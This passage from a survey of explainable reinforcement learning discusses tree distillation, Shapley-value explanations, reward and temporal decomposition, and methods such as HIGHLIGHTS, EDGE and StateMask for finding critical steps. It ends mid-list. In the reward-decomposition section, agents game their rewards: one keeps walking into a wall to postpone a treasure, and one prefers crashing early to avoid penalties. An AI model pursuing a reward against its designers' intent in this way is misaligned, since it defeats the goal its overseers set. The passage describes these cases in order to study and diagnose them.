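In their master's project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a decision tree at most seven levels deep to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree's actions closely matched the network's on the same recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung between two angles instead of staying nearly upright. The reward is one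 point for each step that the pole stays up, so it does not reflect this difference. The constant switching would wear out a real machine.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report a more favourable case in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They extracted decision trees from networks that coordinate simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. If disagreements were independent, about 99% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. Yet the safety properties calculated from the trees were within 0.6 percentage points of those measured by running the networks. For seven drones, the estimated probability of a collision was 0.41% from the trees and 0.38% in simulation. Most disagreements evidently did little harm, so the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's analysis did not arise. The safety calculations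 used a model of how the drones move as well as the trees.

The success also depended on the inputs. Farooq and Iqbal gave the trees 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, agreement was only 78.2%. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong likewise used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, not pixels. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to settings with few inputs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree approximates the network poorly, the extracted policy performs poorly.

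Extraction can fail even when the original policy is already close to a readable program. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, studied policies that blend many possible programs during training and keep only the most probable one at the end. On a task in which a four-legged robot must reach random goals, performance dropped suddenly when the other programs were discarded, and it never recovered, even after the policy was trained for as long again. Their own method narrows the policy to one program gradually during training.

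In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) handle continuous actions by fitting rules that each apply a linear formula in one region of the state space. To limit the build-up of small errors, they add noise to states the network visited, compute the network's actions in the noisy states, and repeat the process in a DAgger loop. They measure agreement with the network separately from task performance, and report better results than existing methods on both across nine control tasks. But they describe their explanations as non-temporal, meaning that the rules link states to actions and do not cover what happens next.

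### Trees that nobody can read

A decision tree with 769 nodes is hard to use as an explanation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) grants that the rules behind an action can always be looked up in a VIPER tree, but argues that people cannot work through a deep one. The drone trees have about 1,800 internal nodes each. A computer can check them, but a person may have to go through up to 15 questions to follow one decision, and nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

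Pruning a decision tree may change how it behaves in the loop, so *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches in stages and runs each smaller tree on the same benchmark as the original. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures a policy's readability without human judges, using the time and memory the policy needs to compute an action. These measurements are easy to repeat, but they only indirectly measure whether a person understands the policy.

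Topin and Veloso suggest summarising the loop instead of the policy. Their method sorts states into groups, first by the action the policy takes and then by the features that most affect the predicted return. It uses recorded transitions to calculate the probability of moving from each group to each other group, and draws the result as a graph. A person can follow the arrows to see what the agent is likely to do next, or look for cycles in which it might get stuck. The probabilities are approximate because the method assumes that the next group depends only on the current one.

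Unlike a tree of rules, such a graph contains information about the environment. If the wind sensor failed in the recorded runs, the graph for road A would lead off the road, and the graph for road B would end in a loop near the centre of the lane. But if the sensor worked in every recorded run, the two graphs would be identical.

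## The case for explaining consequences instead of actions

Topin and Veloso's graph summarises many recorded runs. Other methods explain a single decision, as LIME and SHAP do, but in terms of its consequences. Some divide the expected return among the agent's inputs. Others divide it by type of reward or by time, to show which rewards an action is expected to bring and when.

### One road sign, several explanations

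Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning) in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). In the fuller 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. Outcomes are the measurable results of that behaviour, such as the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, made by the agent's own critic or an outside observer. Any of the three can serve as the payoff in the Shapley formula, and the same input can get very different scores depending on which is used.

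The main example is a car that navigates by road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The car loses 1 point for each action and earns 10 for arriving. With no discounting, the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

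Shapley values also depend on what the car would do if part of the sign were hidden. Agent A, one of two versions that Beechey and colleagues consider, ignores the distance and follows the direction if it is visible. If the direction is hidden, it turns left or right at random.

At the first junction, Agent A turns right with probability 1 if the direction is visible and 0.5 if it is hidden, whether or not the distance is visible. The direction's Shapley value for turning right is therefore ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and the distance's is 0. But the return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so the direction contributes nothing to it.

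At the second junction, hiding the direction makes the car turn left half the time, for a return of 9, and right half the time, for a return of −1. The average is 4, so the direction contributes 9 − 4 = 5 to the return.

| Junction | Quantity explained | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 0 |
| First | Return | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 0 |
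| Second | Return | 5 | 0 |

The direction influences the action equally at both junctions, so an explanation of the action alone would give it the same score at each. Only the explanation of the return shows that the car needs the second sign but not the first.

An input can also lower the return. Beechey and colleagues found that information about the destination had a negative value for a simulated taxi that had not yet picked up its passenger. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

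### A predicted return is not a return

Beechey and colleagues showed that applying SHAP to the critic explains the critic's prediction, not the agent's performance. Several earlier studies used SHAP this way, which is appealing because the critic's output is an estimate of the return.

Hiding a feature from a value function means averaging the function's outputs over states that match the remaining features. Each output is the expected return when the agent acts with every feature visible. The average therefore shows how much an observer's forecast would change without the feature, not how much worse the agent would do without it.

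In the road-sign example, the car makes half its decisions at each junction, so the predicted return with both features hidden is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The direction and the distance each identify the junction, so revealing either one corrects the prediction to 8 at the first junction or 9 at the second. The two features therefore get equal credit, −0.25 each at the first junction and +0.25 each at the second, even though Agent A ignores the distance. The direction gets a negative value at the first junction, where it does no harm.

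Two other examples in the 2023 paper show the same mismatch. In a small grid where moving north is always the best action, hiding the agent's coordinates changes neither its moves nor its return. Yet the Shapley values of the Q-function give the vertical coordinate −0.5 in the starting squares, because an observer who knows it can tell that the agent is further from the goal than average. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the agent must block a line of two. Every game is a draw with perfect play, so the value function is zero for every position, as are its Shapley values for every square. SVERL's values for the actual return are highest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent must notice to avoid losing.

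The values for outcomes and predictions can even have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues studied a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which the code has two letters, each A or B. The code is AB, the agent guesses AA, and it receives a clue that one letter is in the right place. The clue improves the agent's return because it rules out two of the four codes. But it lowers the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code instead of two.

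These examples are deliberately simple, and a best action or value function is rarely constant. But the 2023 paper also compared the two kinds of explanation in every state of a randomly built 80-state grid, and they differed persistently there too. Someone investigating why a critic's estimate suddenly fell would still want the explanation of the prediction, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a ranking of the inputs the agent needs to do well.

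### What hiding an input means

In the road-sign example, the credit each feature receives depends on how the car behaves when it cannot see the whole sign. Agent B drives identically to the first agent when the whole sign is visible, but it can choose the correct turn from either the direction or the distance alone. At the second junction, the two features therefore contribute 2.5 each to the return instead of 5 and 0.

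The values for Agent B come from SVERL's standard rule. When a feature is hidden, the rule averages the policy's action probabilities over the states the policy visits that match the visible features. A distance of 2 miles occurs only at the second junction, so the car still turns left there when the direction is hidden. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the visible features, the averaged policy has action probabilities closest to the original's by mean squared error. But the rule would attribute half of the 5 points to the distance even if the policy network had no connection to the distance input.

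The alternative, as with SHAP on a classifier, is to draw hidden features independently of the visible ones. The direction then gets all the credit if the policy ignores the distance. Beechey and colleagues prefer the standard rule because independent draws can produce impossible states, such as a sign that points right and gives 2 miles, and they consider a policy's response to such a state uninterpretable.

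A more serious limit for closed-loop policies is that SVERL computes its outcome values by hiding features only in the state being explained. The agent acts on partial information whenever it visits that state and on full information everywhere else. Beechey and colleagues chose this definition to isolate what the features contribute in that state. The values do not show what would happen if a sensor failed for the rest of the run.

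On windy road A from the earlier example, the car leaves its lane at step 11 if the wind reading is zero throughout. If the reading is zero only when the car is exactly in the centre, the car moves 0.1 m to the right, the reading returns, and the car stays there for the rest of the run. An explanation based on one state would therefore make the wind sensor look almost unnecessary.

The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides features in every state. In one small grid, this gave the horizontal coordinate a value of 1.43 and the vertical coordinate 0.64. This version better suits questions about which sensors a car needs. Researchers have since computed Shapley values for robots from repeated whole runs.

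Beechey and colleagues prove that the one-state values for behaviour always average to zero over the states a policy visits, so averaging them over a run cannot give an overall ranking. Under the standard rule, for instance, the direction adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second. The average for outcomes can differ from zero, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether it is useful.

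People can misinterpret Shapley values even when the values are exact. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that the taxi's vertical coordinate contributed more to its return than its horizontal one. They reasoned that an agent that knew only its horizontal position might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and pay a penalty. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation had seemed convincing because it considered only some of the feature combinations in the Shapley average. They now warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms and that people should test any explanation they base on them, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps.

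### Approximating the values

Calculating exact outcome values requires the expected return for every subset of features in every state. A 16-square Minesweeper board, with about 175,000 states, was already near the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could calculate. Thirty-six features have about 69 billion subsets.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains outcomes in three steps:

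1. One network receives states with some features replaced by a placeholder and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Several states may look identical once features are hidden, so the network cannot match them all. Training it to minimise squared error makes it predict their average, which is the quantity SVERL needs.
2. Another network learns the expected return when the agent acts on partial information in one state and on full information elsewhere. Its inputs include the state being explained and the list of hidden features, so a single network covers every combination.
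3. A final network learns the Shapley values of all the features at once, using the weighted regression that links LIME to SHAP. A correction then makes the values add up to the required total.

Explanations of behaviour don't need the second step.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the results on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough for exact calculation. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large compared with the behaviour values of 0.25 in the road-sign example, so meeting this threshold does not guarantee that the features are in the right order. Errors also carry over from one step to the next, and networks trained on earlier networks' approximations were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

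They then explained behaviour in versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed about 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network 0.7 to 0.8 million, and neither number clearly increased as the game grew. The computation is therefore manageable, but nobody can calculate exact values for these games to check the results against. A low training error shows only that the Shapley network reproduces the first network's approximations, not that either is right. In the one example they give from the largest game, the empty rows of the board had almost no influence and the most informative recent guesses had the most, as one would expect.

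A simpler variant replaces the first network with one randomly sampled state each time. For behaviour in the small game, this roughly halved the training and was as accurate as using exact averages. Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, but with ten or more, errors stayed relatively low. The researchers have not yet tested whether FastSVERL's explanations help people.

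### Dividing the return by type of reward

SVERL shows which inputs the return depends on, but not what the return consists of. A car that swerves may be avoiding a collision or taking a shortcut, and a single Q-value does not distinguish the two. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the fact that many reward functions are sums of meaningful parts. If there is a separate reward for each type c, the Q-value divides in the same way:

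Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The explanation is the difference between two actions for each type of reward, Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂). Suppose a car can swerve round an obstacle or drive straight on:

| Type of reward | Swerve | Straight on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Collisions | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Comfort | −2 | −1 | −1 |
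| Staying in lane | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Such a table becomes hard to read when there are many types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, the disadvantages add up to 3, so the collision difference of 5 is enough on its own. The explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every advantage in the set is necessary, which here is the loss of 2 in progress. The resulting explanation is that the car swerves because the lower risk of a collision outweighs the lost progress.

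For this account to be true, each Q_c must predict what the agent will collect when it follows its actual policy. An earlier algorithm, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), trains each part as if its own type of reward were the only one that mattered. The target for Q_c is r_c + γ maxₐ′ Q_c(s′, a′), so the progress and collision estimates are based on different policies, which the car cannot follow at the same time. The progress estimate is based on always making the best move for progress, and the collision estimate is based on always making the safest one.

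Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the same next action for every part, the action a⁺ with the highest total, so the target becomes r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). They proved that if the algorithm stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each part converges to the correct value for the best policy.

They compared the algorithms in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, for which they could calculate the correct values. Over five runs, the neural-network version of their algorithm learned the best policy, and its estimates for each type of reward came very close to the correct ones. HRA did neither, and in the square next to the main treasure, its agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The separate estimates showed that the agent kept postponing the treasure for gold that it never went to collect. Collecting the treasure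 would end the episode, while the estimate for gold assumed that the agent would collect some later.

In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the separate estimates revealed a problem in agents that landed well. Their decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, the extra points designers add to speed up learning, such as points for being near the landing pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even close to the ground. The HRA agent preferred to crash early because a short flight avoided penalties for fuel and speed.

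These case studies show how reward decomposition can help developers, and other researchers have since tested it with users. The method works only if the reward has meaningful parts. The lane-following car of Kendall and colleagues earned reward only for speed, so its reward would have no parts to separate. The method also doesn't show when the agent will receive each reward.

### Dividing the return by time

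Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this gap with a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Both routes offer 4 points in total, but the discount factor is 0.95 and the chest takes longer to reach. The Q-values, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, do not show how different the routes are. The expected rewards for each step do:

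| Action | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Temporal Reward Decomposition makes the network output a row of numbers for every action. The row contains the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later steps combined. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the row adds up to the ordinary Q-value.

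The network learns by comparing its predictions at successive steps. Suppose that after the agent moves, the network predicts rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for the steps to come. Before the move, it should have predicted the reward the agent has just received, followed by 0, 1 and 0, each discounted by one more step. Each number can also represent a group of steps, which covers a longer period with the same number of outputs but makes the timing less precise.

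Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way instead of starting from scratch. Separating the rewards did not make the agents play worse. With 25 future steps, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training was about 10% slower. Because retraining produces a new policy, the explanations apply to the new agent and not necessarily to the original.

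From one Space Invaders frame, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how fast it can shoot. Rewards in these games are capped at 1, so a prediction of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance of scoring at that step. The predictions for 6 and 15 steps ahead were sharp, while later ones spread over several steps as the timing became less certain.

The same outputs can be used to compare actions. In Seaquest, firing immediately led to an earlier predicted reward than waiting, but the two sets of predictions then converged. The choice affected when the agent would score but had no lasting effect on how much it would score.

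Towers and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to individual future rewards. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead highlighted the bricks more than the ball. Individual rewards are more informative outputs to explain than the total Q-value. But each map is still a saliency map of one frame, so it only suggests a hypothesis about how the network uses the bricks.

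### The probability of each event

Rewards are not always the consequences a person cares about. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict any outcome that a user defines, step by step. If o is the outcome, the prediction for h steps ahead is

O_h(s, a) = E[o(s_h, a_h, s_h₊₁) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π]

The agent takes action a and then follows its policy π. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, O_h is the probability of the event at that step.

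The method learns these probabilities with fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning. Instead of one estimate of the total over an unlimited future, it keeps a separate estimate Q_h of the discounted total over the next h steps, with this target:

Q_h(s, a) ← o + γQ_h₋₁(s′, a′), where a′ is an action chosen by π

The estimate for five steps therefore builds on the one for four, which builds on the one for three, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next gives the prediction for a single step. With no discounting, if the expected number of pick-ups is 0.3 over four steps and 0.9 over five, the probability of a pick-up at the fifth step is 0.6.

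Using totals as an intermediate step lets the method learn from data collected by a different policy. A policy that always makes the same choice in a state provides no data about the alternatives, so comparing its choice with another action requires data from an agent that tried both. Ruggeri and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the algorithm stores them in a table and the data keep covering every action in every state.

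The method was tested on a taxi that uses a unit of fuel for every attempted move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units of fuel, the most likely plan was to pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and deliver them after 9 or 10. With 9 units, the taxi would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. The predictions revealed that the policy had learned a fuel threshold. They also showed that the taxi with 10 units might run out of fuel around step 10 if it met enough traffic.

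In another state, the policy chose to go south, which would probably deliver the passenger by step 7 but had about a 0.5 probability of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east would have meant refuelling first. South had the higher expected return because the taxi would collect its rewards earlier and lose less reward to refuelling and driving. A developer who finds this risk unacceptable can see from this explanation that the reward function needs changing, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such explanations to adjust the penalty for failure.

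Separate event probabilities also distinguish situations that have the same expected reward. An expected reward of zero may mean that nothing will happen, or that a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 are equally likely. For outcomes that don't divide into distinct events, Ruggeri and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution, but they leave this for later work.

### When the estimates are wrong

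These three decomposition methods all rely on learned estimates of the future, which can be wrong. The estimates also describe the environment in which the agent trained. If a car trains on the sloping road B and then drives on the flat road A, its predictions will not change until it learns from the new road, even though an error there has far greater consequences.

Towers and colleagues present their method as an explanation of the agent's beliefs, so even a wrong prediction is informative. This is a good reply for agents that choose the action with the highest predicted return, because the prediction is the reason for the choice. The HRA agent in Cliffworld walked into the wall because it predicted gold it would never collect, and an explanation that left out this false prediction would have been less accurate. The reply is weaker for agents with a separate actor, such as Kendall and colleagues'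 car, because the actor may not act on the critic's prediction.

It does not apply at all to Temporal Policy Decomposition, which trains its predictors after the policy and separately from it. A wrong probability there is a mistake in the explanation, not something the policy relied on. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore compared their predictions with exact probabilities for the states reached in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. The largest errors are less reassuring, ranging from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for the other actions, depending on the event. Most events are very unlikely at most steps, which keeps the average error low even if a few predictions are badly wrong.

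The errors were mostly underestimates, because the predictors start at zero and each depends on the one for a shorter horizon. The method calculates the probability that the episode has already ended by subtracting all the other probabilities from 1, so that probability is too high. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore label it "terminated/unknown" in their charts. They suggest adding confidence intervals in future, which would help most with comparisons between actions, where the largest errors occur.

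Juozapaitis and colleagues rely on their proof that the separate Q-values converge to the correct ones, but the proof covers only values stored in a table, and most agents use neural networks. The close match in Cliffworld is only modest evidence for networks, because the network there had one input for each square, making it almost a table. However, dividing the Q-value can reveal errors that the total would hide. In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent had large positive estimates for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the training procedure, which had produced small positive values early on and then amplified them.

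Temporal Reward Decomposition's predictions of when rewards will arrive need a more direct test. Towers and colleagues compared the new agents' scores and total Q-values with those of the original agents, but the total can be right even if the predicted timing is wrong. Comparing the predictions with the times at which rewards actually arrive would show whether the timing is right.

If a simulator is available, one can run the policy many times after each possible action and count the outcomes instead of relying on learned estimates. The remaining error comes from the limited number of runs and any differences between the simulator and the real world. For agents that are already trained, one can also show videos of what followed similar past decisions, as Towers (2025) proposes in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. These consequences really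 happened, but in situations that only resemble the one the user is asking about.

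## The case for explaining which moments decided an episode

Decomposed value estimates explain a decision that someone has already picked out. An episode may contain thousands of decisions, most of which hardly affect the result, so a person who wants to know why a car left the road first needs to know which moments caused it. A per-frame method does not identify them, because it produces a map for every frame, whether or not the action in that frame matters. Some researchers therefore argue that the unit of explanation should be a time step, a segment of an episode or a whole trajectory.

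### Ranking moments by the cost of a mistake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent's behaviour in a short video of its most important moments. A state is important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the expected return. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, for example, while missing one of several equivalent turnings in a city does not. Their measure is the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

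I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the quantity VIPER uses to choose training states for its decision trees.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the policy, computes the importance of every state it reaches, and keeps the most important ones. In the experiments, it kept five states from 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man. Each became a clip of 40 steps, ten of which followed the important state. Because the most important moments may all look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. People choosing the better of two agents were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones.

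Suppose a car has these Q-values in three states:

| State | Left | Straight on | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a wide, empty road | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drifting towards the right-hand verge | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Centre of the lane, wall on the right | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the wall first, although two of the three actions there are about equally good and no sensible policy would choose the third. It would rank the drift first if it subtracted the average Q-value instead of the lowest. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. They suggest using the variance of the Q-values or a measure of regret instead.

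A large gap between Q-values is also an estimate, not a measured effect. The lowest Q-value usually belongs to an action that the policy rarely takes, so the critic has little data about it. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. If an agent playing Seaquest has never learned that running out of air ends the game, its Q-values for surfacing and staying down may be almost equal. A summary based on those Q-values would omit the moment that decided the episode.

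The gap also measures the effect of only one wrong action, after which the policy takes over again. If a car steers 20 times a second, a single wrong action may do almost no harm, even where steering wrongly for a whole second would put the car in a ditch. This is a reason to study segments as well as single steps.

Researchers who use the policy's action probabilities instead of Q-values disagree about which states are critical. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a baseline that picks the states with the lowest entropy, where the policy strongly prefers one action. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents, picks those with the highest entropy, where several actions seem plausible. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly looks for states where a robot policy's candidate actions differ. Its example is the moment before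 the robot grasps an object, when the candidate actions differ more than while the arm moves through free space.

These measures identify different moments. A well-trained policy may put nearly all its probability on one action at the edge of a cliff, where a mistake would be fatal, and divide it evenly at a fork between two equally good roads, where the choice does not matter. Low entropy would select the cliff, while high entropy would select the fork. Neither measures how much the result would change if the agent acted differently.

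### Predicting the result from the steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the final rewards of episodes instead of Q-values, and needs only recordings of states, actions and rewards. It fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its steps, and the model's weights indicate which steps matter most.

The model has three parts. A recurrent network first converts each step into a list of numbers that also reflects the steps before it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, then gives each step a value fₜ. It takes into account both the similarity between steps and the similarity between whole episodes. Finally, a linear regression predicts the episode's reward y:

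y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The size of wₜ is the importance of step t. If the result is a win or a loss, the model uses a classifier with a separate set of weights for each outcome. The basic version uses the same weights for all episodes, so step 40 has the same importance in every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. They also describe a version whose weights vary between episodes.

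Nobody can test such an explanation by editing a recording, because a different action would have led to different later states. Guo and colleagues therefore replay the game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, make the agent act at random during those steps, and let the policy finish the game. If the block has l of the game's T steps and the final reward changes by d, the score is

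log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where d_max is the largest possible change. A lower score is better. Suppose random actions during 10 steps of a 200-step game turn a win into a loss, the largest possible change. The score is then log(0.05) − log(1), or about −3.0. If it took 40 steps to produce the same change, the score would be −1.6. EDGE did better than four alternatives in all three games tested: Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

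In another test, EDGE identified the 30 steps that were most often important across 2,000 games the agent had won, and the agent then acted at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 19.9 to 30.3 points for steps chosen by the other methods. Every method had the same number of random actions, so the choice of steps mattered. In the two humanoid games, EDGE was only one or two points ahead of the next best method, a gap within the variation between runs.

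This attack relies on each step number corresponding to a similar situation in every game, which is plausible when games start alike and the same policy plays them. It would work less well for a car in traffic, which at step 40 might be at a red light on one trip and on an empty road on the next.

A step can also predict the result without having decided it. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues took this to mean that the agent lost because it was out of position. But if the paddle could no longer reach the ball by then, no action in those steps would have saved the point, and the decisive mistake came earlier. Training a model to predict results doesn't teach it to highlight the mistake rather than the miss that followed. The replay test can distinguish the two, because random actions don't change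 the result once the point is lost.

*EDGE* also learns only from recorded games. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), the faithfulness of such methods depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. This limits how well they can measure the importance of states that never occurred in those recordings.

### Finding the steps that do not matter

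In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) made random actions part of the method itself. They train a second network, the mask network, to decide at every step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random:

- if the mask network outputs 0, the agent takes the action its policy chose;
- if it outputs 1, the agent takes a random action different from that one.

The aim is to replace as many actions as possible without changing the average total reward, η. Training therefore minimises

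|η(agent with random steps) − η(original agent)|

while requiring the network to output 1 at no less than a set share of steps. Without this requirement, the network could achieve a perfect score by never interfering. The importance of a state is the probability that the network outputs 0 there.

In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. The mask network learns to distinguish these moments by reinforcement learning, with the original policy fixed and treated as part of the environment. Training the network doesn't require the policy's weights or critic, but it does require an environment where random actions are safe, usually a simulator.

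Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, including card and board games and the strategy game StarCraft II. Taking random actions at the chosen steps changed the average reward by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most, so those steps were mostly, but not completely, unimportant. StateMask did better than EDGE and two value-based methods on the replay test in all ten tasks.

They then made the agents act at random at the most important 10% of steps. The table gives the resulting change in win rate, in percentage points:

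| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

Value-max ranks states by their value V(s), and LazyMDP ranks them by the best Q-value minus the average. Value-max did almost nothing in Pong, which makes sense because a high value means the agent is doing well, not that its next action matters. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for value-max, but HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between Q-values, so the comparison does not show how StateMask performs against HIGHLIGHTS. LazyMDP is closer to HIGHLIGHTS and did much better than value-max in Pong, though still far worse than StateMask.

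The results for EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass also need careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues reported a fall of 35.1 points for EDGE, their own method, compared with 2.6 here. The two attacks chose the number of steps differently and may have used different agents, so both figures may be correct, but the ranking of methods evidently depends on such details.

Several moments can also share responsibility for a result. Suppose a car can reach its destination by either of two successive exits. Acting at random at the first exit does not change the result if the policy still takes the second, so the mask network may randomise the first and mark only the second as critical, or do the reverse. A Shapley value would split the credit between the exits, whereas StateMask can credit either one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that helpful and harmful steps in the same episode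 may cancel each other out and go unnoticed.

### Repairing a policy at its critical steps

If a method finds the steps that caused a loss, a developer can look for better actions there instead of searching the whole episode. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times, with random actions at the five most important consecutive steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored the states and actions from those steps in a table. When the repaired agent reaches a stored state, or one extremely close to it, it takes the action in the table. Otherwise, it follows its old policy.

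Over 500 games, the win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. Repairs at steps chosen by the other methods changed the Pong win rate by between −3.66 and +1.89 points, so repairs at the wrong steps can make an agent worse.

Cheng and colleagues instead continued the agent's training from the start of the critical steps. Win rates rose by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu, more than with any of the other three methods. *RICE* (2024) extends this idea by restarting training from a mixture of ordinary starting states and critical ones. It also simplifies StateMask's training by giving the mask network a bonus reward for each step where the agent acts at random.

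These gains are much smaller than the losses from the attacks. This is not surprising, because almost any wrong action at a critical step can lose a game, but repairing the policy requires the right action, which the explanation does not provide. The attacks are therefore good evidence that the steps matter, but the repairs have shown only a modest practical benefit so far.

### Explaining with whole trajectories

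A whole trajectory can serve as an explanation in several ways. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, looked for the past experience that taught an agent to act as it does. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts during training. Their method has five steps:
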